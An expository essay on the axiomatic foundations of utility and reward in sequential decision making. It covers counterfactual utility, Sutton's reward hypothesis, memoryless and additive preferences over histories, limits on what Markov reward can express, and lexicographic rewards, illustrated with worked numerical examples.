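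Halpern and colleagues describe the 2024 theorem as a foundation for this work because it shows how to derive an agent's beliefs and utilities from choices. But the theorem assumes the agent is certain of a single set of equations, so it covers beliefs about several models only if we combine them into one set, with a switch variable that selects which model applies.

### Caring about what would have happened

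Some agents care about both what an action causes and what would have happened otherwise. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who thinks it worse to kill a patient with an experimental drug than to let the patient die on the standard treatment. For such an agent, an outcome includes the decision and the results that each available decision would have had.

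In another of their examples, a judge either releases an arrested person or imposes cash bail. Of such people, 5/6 are not rearrested after release and 6/7 are not rearrested after bail. A judge who cares only about rearrests will impose bail. But suppose the judge assigns utility 1 to releasing someone who is not rearrested but would have been after bail, 0.5 to imposing bail that prevents a rearrest, and 0 to everything else. If whether a person would be rearrested after release is statistically independent of whether they would be after bail, release has an expected utility of 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and bail has 0.5 × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42, so the judge should release the person.

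Critics had objected that such preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Koch and colleagues show that they can if we rank only lotteries over actual results. If we rank lotteries over the fuller outcomes, the preferences satisfy all the axioms, and we can construct the utilities as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

The construction again needs preferences about choices the judge does not face. Within one population, many combinations of utilities and probabilities fit the same ranking of policies. Koch and colleagues therefore require preferences between policies in different populations, and about policies that depend on what would happen to each person under both decisions. No real judge could follow a policy of the second kind, because nobody can observe both results for the same person.

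For the same reason, P(o | do(a)) may not be enough to apply the utilities. Suppose bail never causes a rearrest, and the overall rates of no rearrest are still 5/6 with release and 6/7 with bail. Bail then prevents a rearrest in 1/6 − 1/7 = 1/42 of cases. Release has an expected utility of 0 and bail 1/84, so the same judge should now impose bail. An experiment that assigned release and bail at random would measure the two overall rates but couldn't show whether bail ever causes a rearrest. P(o | do(a)) is always enough only if the judge's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for the result of each decision.

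## Sequences of actions and their effects

The judge makes one decision about each person, and the agents in the earlier examples mostly acted once. An agent who acts repeatedly starts in some state, takes an action, arrives in a next state and acts again there. A transition (s, a, s′) consists of a state, an action and the next state, so it is an action–outcome pair plus the state in which the agent acted. A history is a sequence of transitions, each starting in the state where the previous one ended.

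Reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error, usually evaluates a history by giving each transition a numerical reward and adding up the rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can understand every goal or purpose as maximising the expected value of such a sum. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not imply this, so an agent's preferences must satisfy further conditions to guarantee it.

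### Utilities for whole histories

We can treat each history as a single prize. If the agent's preferences over lotteries of finite histories satisfy the four axioms, the theorem gives every history h a utility u(h). But it doesn't relate the utilities of different histories, even if they differ only in their last step. If an agent always has two actions, and each can lead to two states, there are more than a million ten-step histories from a given starting state, and we would have to measure the utility of each one separately.

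Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that we can turn any such utility function into rewards. The reward for a transition after history h is the amount by which the transition changes the utility of the history so far. If the empty history has utility 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Reinforcement learning normally uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest transition, but these rewards can depend on everything that happened before, so the agent may need to remember the whole history to calculate them. This method works for every u, so it places no further restriction on the agent's preferences, much like Shah's utilities for histories.

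### Memoryless preferences

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) adds one axiom to the original four. Here h·L denotes the lottery L with the history h placed in front of it.

*Memorylessness: for every state s, every history h that ends in s, and all lotteries L and M over histories that start in s, h·L ≽ h·M if and only if L ≽ M.*

The agent may care about the past, but the past must not change which future they prefer from a given state.

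To see what follows, take a transition t that ends in state s′. We can value a lottery L over histories that start in s′ by its own utility, u(L), or by its utility after t, u(t·L). By memorylessness, both methods rank these lotteries in the same order. Both also average over probabilities, because placing t in front of a lottery places it in front of each possible history. By the uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, one must be a rescaling of the other:

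u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L), with m(t) > 0.

If the empty history has utility 0, the reward r(t) is the utility of t on its own. The multiplier m(t) measures how much t raises or lowers the stakes of everything that follows. Instead of one number for each history, we need only two for each transition. (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give the empty history the same utility in every state, so merely being in a good place is worth nothing.)

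Applying the formula repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives

u = r(t₁) + m(t₁)r(t₂) + m(t₁)m(t₂)r(t₃).

Suppose a traveller spends a month studying a language, flies abroad and stays with a family. Studying has a reward of −2 and a multiplier of 1.5, because it makes the rest of the trip matter more. The flight has a reward of −1 and a multiplier of 0.8, because it leaves the traveller tired. The stay has a reward of 10. The utility of this history is

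−2 + 1.5 × (−1) + 1.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 8.5.

The traveller could instead rest for the month, with a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1, or stay in a hotel, with a reward of 5. Before accounting for the first month, the flight and the stay together are worth 7 with the family and 3 with the hotel.

| | Family | Hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Study first | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Rest first | 8 | 4 |

Whether studying the language is worthwhile depends on where the traveller will stay. But staying with the family is better than staying at the hotel whatever the traveller did first, as memorylessness requires. A traveller who would enjoy staying with the family only if they could talk together violates the axiom, unless the description of the state includes whether the traveller speaks the language.

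Memorylessness also simplifies decisions. A policy can depend on the whole history, but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state, provided that every policy has a well-defined expected utility in the long run.

### From multipliers to a plain sum

No sum of rewards can represent the traveller's preferences. With a sum, the difference between studying and resting would be the same in both columns of the table, but it is 0.5 in the first and −1.5 in the second. A fixed discount factor, which shrinks later rewards by the same proportion at every step, doesn't help, because it would affect both rows equally.

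To obtain a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom:

*Additivity: for all histories h and h′ that end in the same state s, all lotteries L and M that start in s, all lotteries N and K, and every probability p, p(h·L) + (1−p)N ≽ p(h·M) + (1−p)K if and only if p(h′·L) + (1−p)N ≽ p(h′·M) + (1−p)K.*

Memorylessness covers only the case where N and K are the same. Additivity also implies Fishburn's condition for separating actions from outcomes, applied here to pasts and futures instead. Under this condition, the traveller would have to be indifferent between two coin tosses. One gives "study, then family" or "rest, then hotel", and the other gives "study, then hotel" or "rest, then family". The traveller values the first toss at 6.25 and the second at 5.25, so the condition fails.

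The axiom also fixes the multipliers. It implies that a coin toss between "t followed by h" and nothing is as good as one between t alone and h alone. The first has utility ½[r(t) + m(t)u(h)], and the second ½[r(t) + u(h)]. If h is better or worse than nothing, m(t) must therefore be 1. With every multiplier equal to 1, the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider agents who care only about the first and last states of a history. For these agents, utility is the value of the last state minus the value of the first. This could describe a chess player who only wants to win, but not a gymnast who is scored on every movement. How the agent got from the first state to the last no longer matters, so these preferences are over outcomes alone, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

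### Ranking policies instead of histories

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already derived a very similar formula, but his prizes are pairs of a starting state and a policy. He avoids ranking histories because, when an agent has risked a disaster that didn't happen, it is unclear whether to judge its history by what happened or by what could have happened.

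Pitis assumes that preferences between these prizes do not depend on the past, and adds three axioms to the usual four:

- The agent is indifferent between policies that differ only in situations that cannot arise.
- The agent ranks plans for what to do after an action in the same way just before and just after taking it. Pitis calls this dynamic consistency.
- If the agent follows a policy for n steps and then does something else, the utility approaches that of the original policy as n grows.

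The utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π is then

R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × the expected utility of following Π from the next state.

The proof again uses uniqueness, because dynamic consistency gives two utility functions for the same ranking of plans. The multiplier Γ can exceed 1 for some actions, as it does when the traveller studies, but the distant future must eventually stop mattering.

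Earlier theories by Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983) assumed that utilities are bounded, so they ruled out multipliers above 1. Repeatedly adding a step with such a multiplier before a good future would make the utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that an agent need not evaluate impossible histories, such as a chess game in which one player keeps making the same opening move.

Pitis also proves that if the agent has a best policy, rewards with a fixed discount can always reproduce it. The reward for an action is the utility of taking it and then making the best later choices, minus the discounted expected utility of making the best choices starting in the next state. The traveller's journey ends, so we can omit the discount. Studying gets a reward of 8.5 − 7 = 1.5, and resting gets 8 − 7 = 1. With these rewards, the best plan is still to study and stay with the family.

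But the new rewards rank the other plans incorrectly. Under them, studying followed by the hotel is worth 4.5 and resting followed by the hotel is worth 4, when the true values are 2.5 and 4. If the family cancels before the month begins, the traveller should rest, but studying has the higher value under the new rewards. Rewards that explain everything an agent does in one situation can therefore mislead us about what the agent would want in another.

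Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prefer histories because they are much simpler than policies and their theorem needs only one extra axiom. It is also easier to ask people which history they prefer, whereas Pitis admits that there is no obvious way for anyone to express preferences over his prizes. However, a preference between histories can reflect a risk that caused no harm only if the states or actions in those histories record that risk.

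### The conditions for the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues use histories too, but theirs consist of observations and actions, and a transition is an observation together with the action that follows it. They add this axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four:

*Temporal γ-indifference: for all lotteries A and B over histories and every transition t,*

[1/(γ(t)+1)](t·A) + [γ(t)/(γ(t)+1)]B ~ [1/(γ(t)+1)](t·B) + [γ(t)/(γ(t)+1)]A,

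where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that can differ between transitions. In terms of utilities, this means

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Placing t in front of two lotteries multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(t). If γ(t) is 1, the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between two coin tosses that differ only in which of two histories t precedes. If B is the empty history, we get u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they have a utility function of this form.

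The utilities of a transition happening once and twice in a row are usually enough to find its reward and discount factor γ. If an hour's swim is worth 10 and two in a row are worth 18, then 18 = 10 + 10γ, so γ is 0.8. Bowling and colleagues' algorithm for constructing rewards uses these two utilities for each transition.

If γ(t) could be any positive number, the new axiom would be equivalent to memorylessness. The upper limit of 1 excludes our traveller's preferences, which don't seem irrational. This limit reflects how reinforcement learning usually discounts the future, and the argument for it is weaker than the argument for the rest of the axiom. If γ(t) is 0, nothing after t matters, as when a game is over.

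The theorem ranks lotteries over finite histories, but an agent must choose between policies that may go on forever. Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its history so far is always at least as good in expectation as the other's. This can leave two policies unranked. For example, if the total reward goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on under one policy and 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on under the other, neither stays ahead. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats the assumptions that link rewards to preferences over policies as one choice among many and leaves a full study of the alternatives to future work.

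### Goals that no reward expresses

Suppose someone puts a sock on their left foot and then one on their right. Each sock can be black or white, and they only want the two to match. The state records only which foot is next. They prefer a black pair to a black left sock with a white right one, so black on the right foot must have a higher reward than white. They also prefer a white pair to a white left sock with a black right one, so white on the right foot must have a higher reward than black. No rewards satisfy both conditions, and positive multipliers don't help, because these preferences violate memorylessness.

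In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove this for the opposite task, in which an agent must use each of two actions in exactly one of two states. A person who wants pasta at one meal and soup at the other, in either order, has a goal of this kind. Abel and colleagues also mention the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction it is. Rewards that make all the acceptable policies optimal also make some unacceptable ones optimal.

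"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" tests how often Markov rewards fail to express a set of acceptable policies. It uses randomly generated sets for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and tests 200 sets for each setting. In nearly all settings, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets, and failures became more common as the policies in a set became less alike. But random sets of policies may be very different from the goals people have, so we can't infer from these results how often real goals cause this problem.

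We can solve the sock problem by including the colour of the left sock in the state and rewarding a match. Pitis describes a general version, in which two histories count as the same new state if they end in the same original state and lead to the same preferences about what to do next. This may require infinitely many states. So memorylessness excludes very little unless we limit what a state may contain, just as independence excludes very little if we can describe outcomes as finely as we like.

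Describing states in more detail can't make a goal satisfy independence if the goal itself violates it. Suppose a taxi driver wants to earn as much as possible on average while keeping the probability of an accident at or below 1%. A fast route earns £100 with a 2% risk, and a slow one earns £60 with none. The driver prefers the slow route because the fast one exceeds the limit. But choosing between the routes by a fair coin flip earns £80 on average with a 1% risk, so the driver prefers the coin flip to the slow route. Independence would then require the driver to prefer the fast route to the slow one. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that goals with such limits can also violate continuity.

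Bowling and colleagues also discuss an agent that dislikes variation in the total reward. The agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it chooses whichever number it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. They attribute this behavior to a violation of temporal γ-indifference and suggest adding the first result to the state.

This lets rewards reproduce the agent's best policy, but not all the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent values a lottery at its average minus three times its variance. They prefer a certain total of 1 to a certain total of 0, but they value an even chance of 0 or 1 at 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so they would rather have 0 for certain than take that chance. This violates independence, no matter how much information the state includes.

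In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, a person may want to be someone who would help in an emergency, even if no emergency occurs. Rewards can't distinguish this person's preferred policy from one that would ignore an emergency, because both produce the same history when none occurs. Pitis's first additional axiom excludes such preferences, and so does Bowling and colleagues' assumption about policies. Excluding them seems reasonable if the agent cares only about what they do and what happens, but not if they care about their character.

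### Lists of rewards

Some agents satisfy independence but not continuity, such as the person who puts life before money absolutely. In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that lists of utilities, in order of priority, can represent such preferences. The agent compares the expected values of the first entries, moves to the second entries only if those are equal, and so on. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend this representation to histories. They call the resulting decision problems lexicographic, because alphabetical order compares words letter by letter in the same way.

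They keep completeness, transitivity and independence, and a version of memorylessness that allows some events to end everything that matters. The formula then has the same form as before:

u(t·h) = r(t) + Γ(t)u(h).

Here u and r are lists of numbers, and Γ(t) is a matrix of multipliers. Higher-priority entries in the future can affect lower-priority entries in the total, but not the reverse. If nothing after t matters, all the multipliers are 0.

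According to the theorem, a list of some fixed, finite length is always enough, but this seems to need a further assumption. Suppose an agent can repeat an event any number of times and considers each additional repetition infinitely better than all the earlier ones. These preferences can satisfy the axioms, but longer histories need longer lists.

Shakerinava and colleagues avoid this difficulty in a simpler case with a single disaster. Under their "Safety First" axiom, any chance of the disaster makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. If preferences among safe lotteries satisfy continuity, two numbers are enough to rank lotteries. The first is minus the probability of disaster, and the second is expected utility with the disaster counted as 0.

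For example, suppose a courier can choose between two roads. The first has a reward of 1 and a 10% chance of a fatal crash. The second has a reward of 100 and two stages, each with a 10% chance of a fatal crash, so the courier survives it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If a crash cancels the reward, the roads are worth (−0.1, 0.9) and (−0.19, 81), where the first number is minus the probability of a crash and the second is the expected reward. The courier takes the first road because avoiding a crash has priority over reward. If both roads carried the same risk, the courier would take the second for its higher expected reward.

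Lexicographic agents avoid some of the taxi driver's difficulties. Someone with a limit on risk may need to choose at random, and their best policy can depend on where they start. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many states and actions, a lexicographic agent has a policy that never randomises and is best from every starting state. However, the proof requires each entry's own multiplier to be below 1. In the formula for a single disaster, the multiplier for safety is exactly 1, so the proof doesn't directly cover that case.

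Absolute priority is as strict for sequences of actions as for a single choice, because the rewards matter only when the risks are exactly equal. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that their theory suits only objectives the agent refuses to trade off, and that these may be uncommon in practice.

### What the theorems take for granted

All these theorems require preferences that no agent could reveal through ordinary choices. An agent in one state never chooses between histories that start in different states. Pitis imagines a designer who ranks the agent's possible futures without knowing which state the agent will be in. Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to any environment, so their agent must rank histories that the actual environment could never produce. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh weaken this requirement somewhat for plain sums. Preferences among histories from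 a single starting state determine all preferences among histories that start in states reachable from it, because we can subtract the utility of getting to the later state.

The usual objections to the original axioms also apply to whole histories. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that rewards cannot express goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. No reward function can therefore represent the preferences of the graduate who can't compare surgery with the orchestra.

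*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead gives up memorylessness from the start, letting the whole history affect how an agent combines the present with the future and how they evaluate risk. It still requires the agent to agree with their future self once the next state is known. It then uses the resulting representation to replace full histories with a smaller set of states.

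Pitis, Bowling and colleagues, and Shakerinava and colleagues did not test their axioms on people. Pitis cites a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, who found little empirical evidence that discounted sums of utility describe human behaviour. He answers that people often violate rationality, and Bowling and colleagues likewise distinguish a person's goals from the behaviour that results from pursuing them. That is a fair reply when people make mistakes, but it isn't a mistake to want something different for dinner from what you had for lunch. Researchers could test memorylessness directly by asking people to rank the same futures after different pasts, which would show how much of the past a state has to include.
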